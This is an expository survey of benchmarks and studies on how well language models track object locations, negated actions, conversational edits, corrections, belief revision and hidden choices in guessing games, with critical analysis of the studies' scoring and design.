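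Accuracy changed by no more than three percentage points when the researchers replaced the objects with invented words such as "rint", or with things that don't belong in a drawer, such as a volcano or justice. This shows that the models weren't relying on familiar pairings such as keys and boxes. The result also weakens the case that tracking requires specialised training on code, since Pythia learned mostly from ordinary text, but it doesn't rule it out, because Pythia's training data included some code.

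### What the comparison with people can support

The human scores reflect quick reading. Drożdż and Heilbron set time limits to capture ordinary comprehension and to keep people from taking notes or consulting a chatbot. But a language model can use every word of the story while it answers. Kim and Schuster had argued that a fair comparison would let people reread the text, and reported having no trouble with the boxes themselves when they could reread. The study is therefore good evidence that large models outperform hurried readers, but not that they outperform careful ones. Excluding low scorers, however, probably raised the human averages.

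Two-way choices make every score look higher. If a model knows the answer in a share k of cases and guesses in the rest, it scores

k + (1 − k)/2

By this formula, Pythia's 89.6% corresponds to getting about 79% of the answers without guessing, and its 53.5% to getting 7%. Some wrong options were also easy to reject. In one published example, a photo goes into a bag and the wrong continuation has Dora taking it out of a drawer. The story never mentioned a drawer, so a model could reject that option without tracking the photo. The example with Emma's wallet is a better test because the wrong option names the place where the wallet used to be.

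The stories also require few updates. In the published examples, no object moves more than once after the reader learns where it is. At level 4, one of the three objects in the questions stays where its owner first put it, as does one of the four at level 5. This is a mild form of the problem Kim and Schuster found with the beakers. Finally, movement is the only kind of change. Nothing breaks, melts, changes owner or turns into something else, and the narrator never retracts a statement.

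### Actions that did not happen

*Multi-Constraint State Tracking with Negation* (Sar, Puri and colleagues, 2026), a student workshop paper, introduced a much harder test at about the same time. The test, MCST, has 100,847 questions about scenes in offices, hospitals, shops and nine other settings. Its distinctive feature is that it includes negated actions. For example, Emma picks up a red book from a desk and later does *not* place it on the shelf. She still has the book, so a model that locates it on the shelf has made an update that the text explicitly ruled out.

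MCST also has five levels. Level 1 involves two people, three objects and three to five actions, none of them negated. Level 3 adds a grid on which people walk and turn. Level 5 has up to eight people, ten objects and 25 actions on a ten-by-ten grid, and about 40% of the actions don't happen. The questions cover who has an object, where it is, how many objects someone holds, which way someone faces and where something was earlier.

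GPT-4o, the best of 14 models, scored 78.4% at level 1 and 34.7% at level 5. Fifteen students, who had half an hour of instruction, a practice round and no time limit, scored 97.3% and 86.7% at the same levels. Their overall score of 94.3% is far above the 75.3% that Drożdż and Heilbron's participants averaged on explicit questions, even though the students' material was harder. Preparation and time evidently make a large difference to human accuracy, so no single figure can represent how well humans track entities.

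Sar and colleagues isolated the effect of negation by raising the share of negated actions while keeping other sources of difficulty constant. GPT-4o's score fell from 72.4% with no negated actions to 49.3% with 40% negated, and four other models lost similar amounts. The drop is striking because a negated action leaves everything in place, so a reader who understands "not" has fewer changes to follow.

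The researchers sorted 500 of the errors by hand. In 47% of them, the model treated the negated action as if it had happened. In 12%, the model handled the negation correctly at first but reverted a few steps later. The second kind of error would produce contradictions between earlier and later answers, but the first need not, because a model can consistently answer that the book is on the shelf and that Emma's hands are empty.

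GPT-3 and Flan-T5 had failed the box task in the opposite way, by reporting the old state after a real change. A test in which every described action takes place can't distinguish a model that follows events from one that updates whenever a verb of movement appears. MCST can, at least for direct statements that something didn't happen. It leaves out sentences such as "he did not arrive on time", which are negated but still imply something about where a person was.

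### Why the tests disagree about how hard tracking is

On the two 2026 tests, Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion parameters scored near 100% on the tidying stories and 70.1% at level 1 of MCST. Level 1 has no negated actions and no grid, so neither can explain the gap. The number of actions doesn't explain it either, since level 1 has three to five, close to the number in the tidying stories.

Part of the explanation is that MCST asks for more than locations. Even GPT-4o, averaged over all levels, answered 58.7% of location questions correctly but only 48.3% of questions about how many objects a person had. Faulty questions may also contribute. In one of the paper's examples, Emma starts at position (5,5) and does not move a step east, yet the listed answer is (5,7), which the text does not support. But the students could hardly have scored 97.3% at level 1 if many of its questions were faulty, so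 such questions can account for only a little of Qwen's 30% error rate there, and the rest of the gap remains unexplained.

Test questions also differ in how much of the text a model must use to answer them. A model can say where Mara's key is by finding the last sentence in which it was moved. To say what is in Box 2, it has to combine the opening description with every operation that added or removed something. Drożdż and Heilbron asked the first kind of question, and Kim and Schuster asked the second. Neither score shows how a model reaches its answer, which Tang and colleagues have studied by looking inside models as they solve the box task.

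Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *WMIP*, gave 18 models short lists of gains, losses and transfers of points among three people and asked for one person's total. In their example, Leo starts with 15 points, receives 2 from Carol, loses 2 and then loses 3, which leaves him with 12. When the lists had three to seven updates and the models could not write out the steps, they were right 31.7% of the time, although they got 84.9% of single sums right. On lists of similar length in which each update simply assigned a new colour, location or status, they were right about 90% of the time. The models were far better at replacing an old value than at adding to it, but only the points lists required arithmetic, so the comparison doesn't isolate updating completely.

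Scoring rules can widen such gaps. In Yang and Ettinger's game, 92% of single facts and 22% of complete lists were correct. If each of the 20 facts had an independent 92% chance of being right, the whole list would be right in

0.92²⁰ ≈ 19%

of cases, which is close to what they found.

The required form of the answer also matters. OLMo 2, another open model family that Drożdż and Heilbron tested, improved by up to 52.4 percentage points on explicit questions after training to follow instructions. It showed no general improvement on implicit questions, and the smallest version dropped from 88.5% to 78.0% on them. The training apparently taught the models to express what they could already track.

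Hou and colleagues found a more extreme case in a newer model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 out of 60 on the points task because it began with an explanation and reached the 16-token limit before finishing. When they raised the limit to 512 tokens and counted the last number in the reply, it scored 60 out of 60. The zero measured a failure to answer briefly. The two scores don't measure the same ability, because the longer limit also let the model write out its working.

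The clearest results on newer systems come from the same study, which included GPT-5.2 and three Claude 4.5 models, all from 2025. MCST and the tidying stories used models from 2024 or earlier, except for some 2025 versions of OLMo 2 in the tidying stories. With its reasoning mode switched off, GPT-5.2 correctly answered all 90 questions about reassigned colours, locations and statuses, and 56 of the 60 short points problems. On lists of 10 to 100 updates, still without being able to write out intermediate steps, it got 21 of 140 right. At any length from 50 updates up, none of the 18 models got more than 2 out of 20 right.

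## Conversations with small edits and corrections

In the box and room tests, each text describes one situation, and researchers vary how much happens in it. Vashistha and colleagues instead changed a few words in a conversation and asked about both versions. If a model has a local world model of the conversation, its answer should change when the edit changes the fact in question and otherwise stay the same.

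Their test, PragWorld, uses conversations between two people from two older datasets, GRICE and CICERO. Both contain many remarks whose meaning the listener has to infer. There are seven kinds of edit:

| Edit | Original | Edited version |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Did Noah leave oranges in the garage? He didn't. | He did. |
| Variable substitution | Did you leave oranges in the garage? I left the watermelons there. | I left the oranges there. |
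| Variable swap | Did you leave oranges in the garage? I left the watermelons there. | The oranges and watermelons trade places in the question and the reply. |
| Quantity change | Two strawberries are in the backyard. | Three are. |
| Quantifier change | All the grapefruits are in the playroom. | Some are. |
| Logical connective change | Jack put apples and oranges in the backyard. | Apples or oranges. |
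| Injecting inconsistent data | A birthday cake has fifty candles. | The cake changes colour whenever someone claps. |

Vashistha and colleagues applied these edits by hand to 77 seed conversations, 44 from GRICE and 33 from CICERO, to make a manual split of 500 yes/no items. They kept an item only if two of them agreed on it. They also made a synthetic split of 2,114 items. GPT-4 wrote new conversations for it, a program edited them and filled in question templates, and the researchers supplied the answers.

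The main score is robust accuracy. A model earns credit for a conversation only if it answers correctly on the original and on every edited version. These are some of the results on the manual split, in per cent:

| Model | Originals | Edited versions | "Yes" items | "No" items | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 71.4 | 70.9 | 52.7 | 93.7 | 42.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 78.6 | 74.1 | 66.1 | 86.1 | 49.0 |
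| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.5 | 72.1 | 54.9 | 94.6 | 49.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54.1 | 53.2 | 17.0 | 98.7 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 65.3 | 64.2 | 93.5 | 28.3 | 22.4 |

GPT-3.5 did about equally well on the original and edited conversations, so the edits didn't make them harder on average. But it got every version right for fewer than half of the conversations. On the synthetic split, where the questions were more uniform, its robust accuracy was 67.2%.

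Several models were strongly biased toward one answer. Llama-3.2-3B was right on 98.7% of the items whose answer was "no" and 17.0% of those whose answer was "yes", so it answered "no" about 90% of the time. Qwen2.5-1.5B was biased toward "yes".

### How much of the drop is arithmetic

Robust accuracy, like Yang and Ettinger's score for complete lists, would be lower than accuracy on single items even if the edits had no special effect. How much lower depends on the number of versions in each group. The following calculation is not in the paper, but uses its figures. The percentages for the manual split match 98 originals and 402 edited versions, which together make 500 items. A group therefore has 5.1 items on average. (There are more groups than seed conversations, probably because some conversations came with more than one question.) If GPT-3.5 had an independent 71% chance of being right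 on each item, its robust accuracy would be about

0.71⁵·¹ ≈ 17%

The actual figure was 42.9%. Unequal group sizes would raise the expected figure, but only to about 28% if every group has at least one edited version and at most one of each kind. The errors therefore cluster by conversation. GPT-3.5 tended to get all versions of a conversation right or several of them wrong.

GPT-3.5's preference for "no" accounts for some of this clustering. If every version within a group had the same right answer, and the model's errors were independent apart from its different accuracy on "yes" and "no" items, its robust accuracy would be about 34%. That estimate overstates the effect of the preference, since roughly a third of the edits change the answer. Even combined with the most unequal group sizes, the preference would bring robust accuracy to only about 40%. The rest of the clustering probably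 comes from the conversations themselves, for example from a remark that the model misreads in every version, although 98 groups are too few to be sure.

Vashistha and colleagues take the low robust accuracy as a sign that the models' world models are brittle. The clustering suggests a milder reading for GPT-3.5, that some of the failures come from conversations it got wrong from the start. But the problem remains, because robust accuracy would be 71% if each conversation were either entirely right or entirely wrong.

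### Insensitivity and contradiction

Suppose a conversation says that Noah didn't leave oranges in the garage, and an edited version says that he did. If a model answers "no" both times when asked whether he left them there, its second answer is wrong because it didn't account for the edit. That answer contradicts the edited conversation, but it doesn't contradict the model's first answer, because the two answers are about different versions of the conversation. A researcher who pooled the answers and looked for conflicts would count the correct pair, "no" and then "yes", as a contradiction.

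For an edit that changes the right answer from "no" to "yes", there are four possible results:

| Answer to the original | Answer to the edited version | Result |
|---|---|---|
| no | yes | both right |
| no | no | insensitive, second answer wrong |
| yes | yes | insensitive, first answer wrong |
| yes | no | sensitive, but both answers wrong |

If researchers know that an edit reverses the correct answer, they can count insensitive pairs, in which the model gives the same answer to both versions, without knowing which answer is right in either version. Each such pair contains exactly one error. Like a contradiction rate, the count gives a lower bound on errors, because it misses pairs in which both answers are wrong. If an edit leaves the correct answer unchanged, a pair with different answers contains exactly one error.

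Of PragWorld's published scores, flip accuracy comes closest to measuring insensitivity. It is the share of correct answers on versions whose edit changed the correct answer. Llama-3.2-3B scored 63.3% on these versions, compared with 53.2% on all edited versions. It nearly always said "no", so it probably scored higher because most of these edits changed the correct answer from "yes" to "no". A model can score well on such items without ever changing its own answer.

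### Tracking, implicature and fine-tuning

A separate experiment tested whether models can keep track of what a conversation has established so far. Vashistha and colleagues cut 15 of the original conversations into progressively longer parts and asked 364 questions about the people and things mentioned, half with the answer "yes" and half with "no". GPT-3.5 got 86.0% right and Llama-3.1-8B 85.2%. The smallest models were near the 50% expected from guessing. Llama-3.2-1B, for example, scored 52.2% overall: 6.0% on "yes" questions and 98.4% on "no" questions.

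GPT-3.5's 86.0% is well above its 71.4% on the original conversations in the main test. The questions differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that much of the main test's difficulty comes from something other than tracking objects. One possible source is implicature, which is meaning that a speaker conveys without stating it. "I left the watermelons there" answers a question about oranges only if the listener takes it to mean that the speaker left no oranges. "Some grapefruits are in the playroom" is logically compatible with all of them being there, but listeners usually take "some" to mean "not all". Similarly, if a listener is told that Jack put apples or oranges in the backyard, they can conclude that he didn't put both there only if they take "or" to mean "but not both". A model that interprets these words more literally than Vashistha and colleagues do gets the item wrong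 even if it has tracked every object.

They also fine-tuned eight open models on the synthetic split, and robust accuracy on the manual split rose for all of them. The gain was 3 percentage points for Phi-3.5-mini, 10 for Llama-3.1-8B (to 59.2%) and 29 for Llama-3.2-3B (to 49.0%). Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on "yes" items rose from 17.0% to 63.9%, while on "no" items it fell from 98.7% to 87.4%, so much of its gain came from losing the habit of saying "no". Scores on the 364 questions improved as well. (The researchers also traced some errors to particular layers of the models.)

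The models tested were already small or old when the paper appeared at a conference in early 2026. The open models had half a billion to 16 billion parameters, and the only closed one was a 2023 version of GPT-3.5. The results therefore don't show how well current models handle such edits.

### When a customer changes a request

When someone edits a conversation, the model sees only the new version. In ordinary conversation, the speaker corrects the old statement, which stays in the context window. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Exploring Conversational Adaptability*, tested such corrections with 8,001 dialogues based on MultiWOZ, a dataset of conversations with customers looking for trains, hotels, restaurants and sights. In one example, the customer asks for a college to visit and in the next turn asks for a park instead. Several turns later the customer asks, "What type of attraction am I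 interested in?" The right answer is "park", and "college" is a stale state.

Some corrections were implicit, with only an opening such as "Actually" or "In fact" to signal the change. Explicit corrections named both the old request and the new one, or said outright that there had been a mistake. The customer either repeated the whole sentence with the new request in it or gave only the new detail ("In reality, park"). For GPT-3.5, with a list of options in the final question, the results of a single run were as follows:

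| Correction | New request | Old request | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit, whole sentence | 66.6% | 20.7% | 12.7% |
| Implicit, new detail only | 46.7% | 39.7% | 13.6% |
| Explicit, whole sentence | 73.7% | 13.8% | 12.5% |
| Explicit, new detail only | 71.0% | 16.0% | 13.0% |

Even without a correction, GPT-3.5 named the customer's request only 86.7% of the time. GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5 after corrections, naming the new request 58.4% of the time after implicit ones and 70.3% after explicit ones. Chen and Huang suspect that training GPT-4 to resist manipulation also made it less willing to accept changes.

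The implicit corrections are ambiguous. In a published example, the customer's second sentence still contains the word "also", so a reader could think that the customer wants to see both a college and a park. The explicit corrections are clear, but the old request still came back in about one answer in seven. Chen and Huang also added a reply to these conversations in which the assistant confirmed that it had updated its memory, so the improvement may come from that reply as much as from the customer's wording.

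As a control, Chen and Huang swapped the two requests so that the original one came last. A model that only repeated the latest request would do equally well in either order. GPT-3.5 named the latest request 80.4% of the time in the swapped order and 66.6% in the normal order, possibly because the rest of each dialogue was written for the original request and still fits it better, though they rarely saw that request mentioned again by name.

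### When evidence changes

A correction can also affect conclusions that a model has already drawn. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "contextual belief management" for knowing when to revise a conclusion, when to keep it and what to ignore. Its test, BeliefTrack, gives a model a fixed list of hypotheses and one piece of evidence per turn. After each turn, the model must name every hypothesis that is still possible, and a program checks the answer.

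In one of the two tasks, the hypotheses are rules about groups of three numbers. Suppose the candidates include "the numbers are in ascending order" and "the sum is greater than 10", and the model is told that 3, 8, 1 satisfies the hidden rule. The numbers aren't in ascending order, which rules out the first hypothesis. Their sum is 12, so the second remains possible. A few turns later, the model is told that this was wrong and 3, 8, 1 does not satisfy the rule. It then has to drop the second hypothesis and bring back the first. In the other task, the hypotheses are possible faults in an electrical circuit and the evidence consists of instrument readings.

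Xu and colleagues count three kinds of failure. In a failed stay, the new evidence is redundant but the model doesn't give the unchanged correct list. In a failed update, it doesn't give the right list after a correction. In a failed isolation, the model succeeds on the plain version but fails when the researchers add irrelevant remarks that favour a wrong hypothesis, such as praise or a confident assertion from an authority. For Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model from 2026, the failure rates were:

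| Failure | Number rules | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Failed stay | 47.0% | 43.2% |
| Failed update | 60.0% | 62.7% |
| Failed isolation | 83.7% | 95.4% |

The scoring is strict because an example counts as failed if any of several repeated runs fails. With three independent runs, a failure rate of 60% would correspond to only about 26% per run. Besides tracking, the task requires the model to work out which hypotheses each piece of evidence excludes. Failed stays, which indicate how hard this is without a correction, were already common, so corrections made a difficult task somewhat harder. Failures became more frequent as more turns separated the faulty evidence from its correction.

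Some failed stays are contradictions, because the model changes its list when nothing has happened to justify the change. In others, the model repeats a list that was already wrong.

Telling the model to keep a current set of valid evidence and recheck every hypothesis against it didn't reliably help. With these instructions, Qwen3.5-9B's rate of failed updates on number rules *rose* from 60% to 69%. Training worked much better. Xu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on many examples and receives a reward for each answer, here

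number of hypotheses on both lists ÷ number on either list

where the two lists are the model's and the correct one. Training on number rules reduced failed updates on new number rules to 8% and on circuits, which the model had not practised, to 21.4%. Failed isolation on number rules fell to 18.6%, although the training examples contained no irrelevant remarks. These results suggest that much of the failure comes from habits that training can change. In a pilot on 135 number-rule examples with irrelevant remarks, larger models, including GPT-5.2, also made many errors.

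A model can also react too strongly to a withdrawal. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, told models to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. In their example, B has both priority and the highest score. The user then withdraws the statement about priority, but B is still the right choice because of its score. Ten open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters all answered correctly at first. After the withdrawal, they were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should change, but only 46.7% when it should stay the same. Having the models write a brief reason first raised the second figure to 74.5%.

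The models had apparently treated a conclusion as lost when a reason for it was removed. A test with only answer-changing corrections would have made them look almost perfect. The pattern didn't hold on a state-tracking task adapted from bAbI, an older collection of short artificial stories. Models answering directly were right 64.5% of the time when the answer should stay the same and 56.4% when it should change. When they gave a brief reason, both figures were about 80%. *AGM-Bench*, a test with 2,400 artificial reasoning scenarios, found both kinds of error in seven models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. When one revision followed another, these models kept retracted information and also gave up beliefs that the new evidence didn't affect.

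### Consistency in the newest models

The strongest models of late 2026 are far more accurate on simple questions, but they still don't answer them correctly every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. The questions form 136 families of four that test the same skill with different names, details or images. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when credit for a family required four correct answers to each of its questions. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on this stricter measure, at 92.4%, while Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 91.2% on single tries to 63.0%.

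This measure resembles robust accuracy, but the errors cluster less within a family. Gemini 4 Carbon had a 93.8% chance of answering a question correctly four times out of four. If its failures on the four questions in a family were independent, it would succeed on 0.938⁴, or about 77%, of families. It actually succeeded on 80.5%, so a model's failure on one question is a weak predictor of failure on the others. In PragWorld, independent failures would have given 17%, but the actual figure was 43%. One reason may be that PragWorld's versions share nearly all their text, so a single misreading can cause errors in several of them, whereas a family in Humanity's First Exam may use four different pictures.

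Repeated tries at the same question tended to succeed or fail together. If the 16 answers to a question were independent, Gemini 4 Carbon, with a single-try accuracy of 95.6%, would get all 16 right only about 49% of the time (0.956¹⁶). This clustering would fit the kind of self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues found.

Kelly and colleagues selected questions that at least one earlier model had answered wrongly, so the failure rates are higher than they would be for everyday questions. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, which has little to do with following a conversation. Another 8% were closer to the insensitivity that PragWorld was designed to find. In these cases, the model accepted a false premise or missed a changed detail and answered the familiar version of the question, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition was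 different.

Only six of the 136 question families in Humanity's First Exam involve following an object's state or location through a series of moves. On these, the 18 models' scores for complete families were on average 18.7 percentage points higher at their highest reasoning setting than at a low one. The gain was 1.9 points for counting objects in pictures. More reasoning evidently helps current models keep track of moves. However, every question is a single turn, so none tests a correction that arrives after the model has answered.

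## Commitments that accumulate over many turns

In a long conversation, a model's earlier answers limit what it can consistently say next. If Mara's key must be in a red, blue or green box, and the model has said it isn't in the red or blue one, the green box is the only place left. Some researchers therefore test all the statements in a conversation together. The conversation fails once the statements made so far are no longer *satisfiable*, meaning no possible state makes them all true.

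Repeating the test after every turn shows when the first contradiction occurred. Unless the model withdraws a statement, the contradiction remains, because adding statements can't make an inconsistent set consistent. The survival curve, the share of conversations still free of contradiction after each turn, can therefore only stay level or fall.

### Guessing a number

Huang and colleagues tried their number-guessing game on 17 models, with 200 separate trials for each possible number from 1 to n. The "yes" probabilities should add up to 1 if the model chooses its number before the question.

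To see why, let pᵢ be the probability that the model chooses the number i. If it answers honestly, it says "yes" to a question about i exactly when it has chosen i. The probability of a "yes" to that question is then pᵢ. Since the model chooses exactly one number,

P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to n) = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ = 1

The choice doesn't have to be random. A model that always picks 7 would answer "yes" to 7 and "no" to every other number, and the sum would still be 1.

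For ten numbers, the sums ranged from about 0 to 1.2. Eleven of the 17 models had sums below 0.05, so they answered "no" to almost every number. Each "no" is plausible on its own, since a guess among ten numbers is usually wrong, but a model that had chosen a number would have to answer "yes" to that one. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models estimate how likely a guess is to be right instead of checking it against a number they have chosen. Other researchers have found a general bias toward answering "no", which would have the same effect.

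A sum near 1 is much weaker evidence that the model did choose a number. A model that said "yes" at random to a tenth of the questions would also reach 1 without choosing anything. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 0.98 and one version of GPT-4o scored 1.085, both within sampling error of 1. But when Huang and colleagues gave the same version of GPT-4o other ranges, its sum was 0 for two numbers, 2.18 for three and 0.08 for twenty, so its sum near 1 with ten numbers was probably a coincidence.

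### The Yes-No Game

The game with a secret object is a version of Twenty Questions. Each question compares the object with another by volume, length, weight, density or hardness. After each answer, a program works out the *feasible set*, which contains every object that fits all the answers so far:

Sₜ = {x : x fits answers 1 to t}

The conversation fails at the first turn where Sₜ is empty. Here is an example with the 15 objects that Huang and colleagues ranked by weight, from a coin to a train:

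| Question | Answer | Feasible set |
|---|---|---|
| Is it heavier than a cat? | yes | bicycle, television, refrigerator, tiger, cow, rhino, elephant, train |
| Is it lighter than a cow? | yes | bicycle, television, refrigerator, tiger |
| Is it heavier than a rhino? | yes | none |

A "no" to the third question would have left four objects.

Huang and colleagues ran 200 games of up to 250 random questions with each of two models. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in every game, after 41 questions on average. GPT-4o completed all 250 questions in 13.5% of its games, and it contradicted itself after about 75 questions on average.

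The count probably misses some contradictions. The published rankings cover 60 objects, but each object appears in only one of the five lists, and Huang and colleagues assign every failure to a single attribute. The program therefore seems to have checked each attribute separately, so it would not have flagged an object that was heavier than a train but smaller than a golf ball.

Their explanation is that a person who has chosen a tiger only has to compare the tiger with the next object, whereas a model that has chosen nothing must make each answer fit all the earlier ones. This gets harder as the answers accumulate. Within one ranking, however, only two earlier answers matter: those that set the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit. In the example, these are "heavier than a cat" and "lighter than a cow". A model that tracked both limits for each of the five attributes could finish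 the game without contradicting itself or choosing an object, but it would still have to find those limits among as many as 250 earlier answers.

### Hidden choices and faulty comparisons

Huang and colleagues tested their explanation by giving GPT-4o some of what it was supposedly missing. In one version they put the rankings in its instructions, in another they named the object at every step, and in a third they did both. To compare the results, suppose that the risk of a first contradiction is the same at every question. If the risk is h, the share of games that survive 250 questions is (1 − h)²⁵⁰. This gives the figures in the last column, which are not in the paper:

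| What GPT-4o was told | Games completed | Risk per question |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 13.5% | 0.8% |
| the rankings | 3.0% | 1.4% |
| the object | 21.0% | 0.6% |
| both | 27.5% | 0.5% |

In the bottom row, the object was named at every step, so the model didn't have to keep it in mind. It still contradicted itself in almost three quarters of the games, and the risk per question fell by only about a third. Many of the contradictions must therefore have come from faulty comparisons, not only from a missing hidden choice. This doesn't fit well with Huang and colleagues' conclusion that the main bottleneck is keeping a hidden object in mind.

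Some comparisons were also hard to make. Each object appears in only one list, so a model told that the object is a tiger could find the tiger's place in the list ordered by weight but would have to judge for itself whether a tiger is harder than a brick. If it answers such a question in two different ways, that is weak evidence about its memory. With both aids, GPT-4o had the most failures on density, where many such questions arise.

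The constant risk is only an approximation. If it held exactly, the failed games without any aid would have lasted about 86 questions on average, but Huang and colleagues report 75. The contradictions came slightly earlier than expected under a constant risk, so these averages provide no evidence that the risk kept rising as answers accumulated. A mixture of easy and hard games could still hide such a rise, because the hard games would end first.

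### Does the model choose anything?

Before these experiments, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argued in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that a model playing Twenty Questions doesn't commit to an object as a person would. It generates each answer to fit the previous ones, and every object that fits them all remains possible. They proposed a check for chat programs that let the user regenerate a reply. When the user gives up and asks what the object was, the model names one. If the user regenerates that reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits the same answers, which wouldn't happen if it had settled on an object at the start.

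*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) gives a stricter version of the argument. Suppose an experimenter asks a model to choose a number secretly and reply only "DONE", with random sampling switched off until the final question. Every run, including the model's state, is then identical up to that point. If sampling is switched on for the last reply and the runs name different numbers, the difference must have arisen in that reply. The model therefore can't have chosen a different secret number in each run, though it may still lean strongly towards one number every time it reads those instructions.

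The problem can also be stated as a theorem. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) considers a model whose only record of the game is the conversation the player can see. Suppose the guesses so far leave two possible words, "cat" and "car", and the player guesses T. The correct reply depends on which word is the secret, but the visible conversation is the same in both cases. The model therefore gives each reply with the same probability in both cases, and those probabilities can't be right for both words. Such a model can't both keep the word secret and guarantee replies consistent with a word fixed at the start.

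To test this, Baldelli and colleagues stopped each game after four turns and continued it in separate branches. In one branch they asked the model for the secret. In the others they asked whether it was a particular word, using five candidates that all fitted the game so far. A model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed and denied the rest. Four open models passed 2% to 12% of the time in Hangman and 2% to 26% of the time in a second task, in which the model plays a patient with an undisclosed illness.

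The best remedy was a private notebook, a short text that the program updated at every turn and showed to the model but not to the player. With it, the largest model passed every Hangman game. Qwen3-32B passed up to 92% of Hangman games with a notebook but only 16% to 20% of the patient games, where keeping all of its hidden reasoning didn't help either. As in the Yes-No Game, storing the choice removed only one cause of inconsistency.

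### Staying consistent without a secret

The theorem doesn't imply that a model without a secret has to contradict itself. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) work this out in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* for Bulls-and-Cows, a game in which the host thinks of a five-digit number with no repeated digits. After each guess, the host says how many digits are in the right place and how many belong in another place. If the number is 12345, the guess 12385 has four digits in the right place. The guess 45987 has none, but its 4 and 5 belong in other places.

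There are 27,216 possible numbers, so a program can compute the feasible set exactly. In simulated games with an honest host, one guess typically cut this set to 3,864 numbers, two guesses to 542, and three to about 54. By the fifth guess, only one was left. A host with no number in mind can give a careless answer early on without contradicting itself, but soon almost every possible answer would contradict an earlier one.

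Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated several hosts that had no number. One host ignored the earlier answers and gave feedback that was plausible for the latest guess alone. It had contradicted itself in 12% of games after two turns, 79% after five and all of them after seven. Another host respected the earlier answers on 95% of turns and still contradicted itself in 12% of games. That share rose to 24% when the host respected them on 90% of turns, and to 41% at 80%. Although these games last only about six turns, even a fairly reliable host often contradicts itself before the end.

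One host picked a number at random from the feasible set at each turn and gave the feedback for that number. It never contradicted itself, and its games took 5.92 guesses on average, the same as games with a host that had fixed its number in advance. No satisfiability test can distinguish these two hosts, so a player who wants proof that the number was fixed needs something else, such as an encrypted copy published before the first guess.

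A contradiction doesn't prove that the model never made a choice either. In *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) played two games in which they asked Gemini 3 to think of a number from 1 to 100 and say whether it was higher or lower than each guess. The fast version answered that its number was lower than 60, lower than 41 and higher than 70. The version that reasons before replying chose 42 in its hidden reasoning and correctly answered "lower" to a guess of 60, but it answered "lower" again when the next guess was 42. According to Mozer and colleagues, the number was still in the model's input at that point. These are single examples, but in the second the model had clearly made a choice and didn't use it.

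Such failures persist in recent products. On 26 November 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games of Bulls-and-Cows in Turkish against ChatGPT's voice mode. It claimed to have chosen a number each time and contradicted itself in all five games, with the first contradiction in each coming between the fourth and seventh turns. It also rejected a guess that was the only number still consistent with its answers. Scoring errors may explain some of the contradictions, since it is easy to make mistakes when comparing two five-digit numbers aloud. Five games are too few to estimate a rate.

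### When the user sets the constraints

In the guessing games, the model's own answers create the constraints. In a more practical case, an assistant has to respect a user's growing list of requirements. Kawada used 816 scheduling, seating and logic problems of this kind, in a test called DRIFT-BENCH. The user adds one to three constraints per turn over four to ten turns, and the model has to return a complete solution after each turn. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of constraints can be satisfied, counts the solution as correct if it meets every constraint so far.

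The system also extracts the constraints from each exchange and stores them in a ledger. This makes it possible to separate two kinds of failure. If L is the ledger and A is the model's latest solution, then

- *contradiction* means that L is unsatisfiable by itself
- *drift* means that L is satisfiable, but L and A together are not.

In one seating problem, the user puts Karen in seat 3 in the first turn, and three turns later the model puts her in seat 4. This is drift because no entries in the ledger conflict with each other.

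Kawada compared four ways of running each of four open models. The most successful, MUS-Repair, gives the model up to two chances to correct itself. If the ledger is contradictory, the model receives a smallest group of constraints that cannot all hold. If the solution violates the ledger, the feedback reports a conflict but doesn't identify the broken constraint. MUS-Repair raised the share of correct turns by 1.8 to 15 percentage points over the next best method. Nearly all the remaining errors (98% to 100%) were drift, as defined here.

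### How much of this follows from the design

Kawada interprets the results to mean that models stop contradicting themselves after this feedback but keep forgetting. The lack of contradictions is largely due to how the problems were made. The program that generated them accepted a new constraint only if it was consistent with all the earlier ones, so a ledger of what the user said can become contradictory only if the extraction step records something wrong.

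The figures from the repair runs support this. Counting first attempts and retries, the checks found a contradictory ledger 219 times and a solution that violated a satisfiable ledger more than 34,000 times. Contradictions were already rare before repair, and repair removed few of them. Qwen3-32B accounted for nearly all the contradictory ledgers, and its ledger was satisfiable after repair in only about 15 of the 87 affected turns. Kawada has no equivalent records for the three methods without repair, so the study can't show that repair changed the balance between the two kinds of error.

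The split also depends on which statements the solver checks together. Seating Karen in the wrong place contradicts what the user said, and it would count as a contradiction if the solver checked the ledger and the solution together. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) takes a similar approach. Its formula starts with the facts of the problem, and the solver adds each of the model's answers in turn, so an answer that violates those facts makes the whole set unsatisfiable. Drift is still a useful category because it identifies cases where the stored constraints are sound but the model used them incorrectly.

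It is less clear that drift means forgetting, because a model can also violate a constraint when it can't solve the puzzle. Even with repair, Qwen3-8B got 28% of first turns wrong, when there were no earlier turns to forget. The seating problems ended with slightly fewer constraints than the scheduling problems (11.2 on average against 12.8), but they were much harder. With repair, gpt-oss-120b was right on 87% of scheduling turns and 36% of seating turns. Seating seven people around a table so that every rule about neighbours holds is difficult even with the full list in view.

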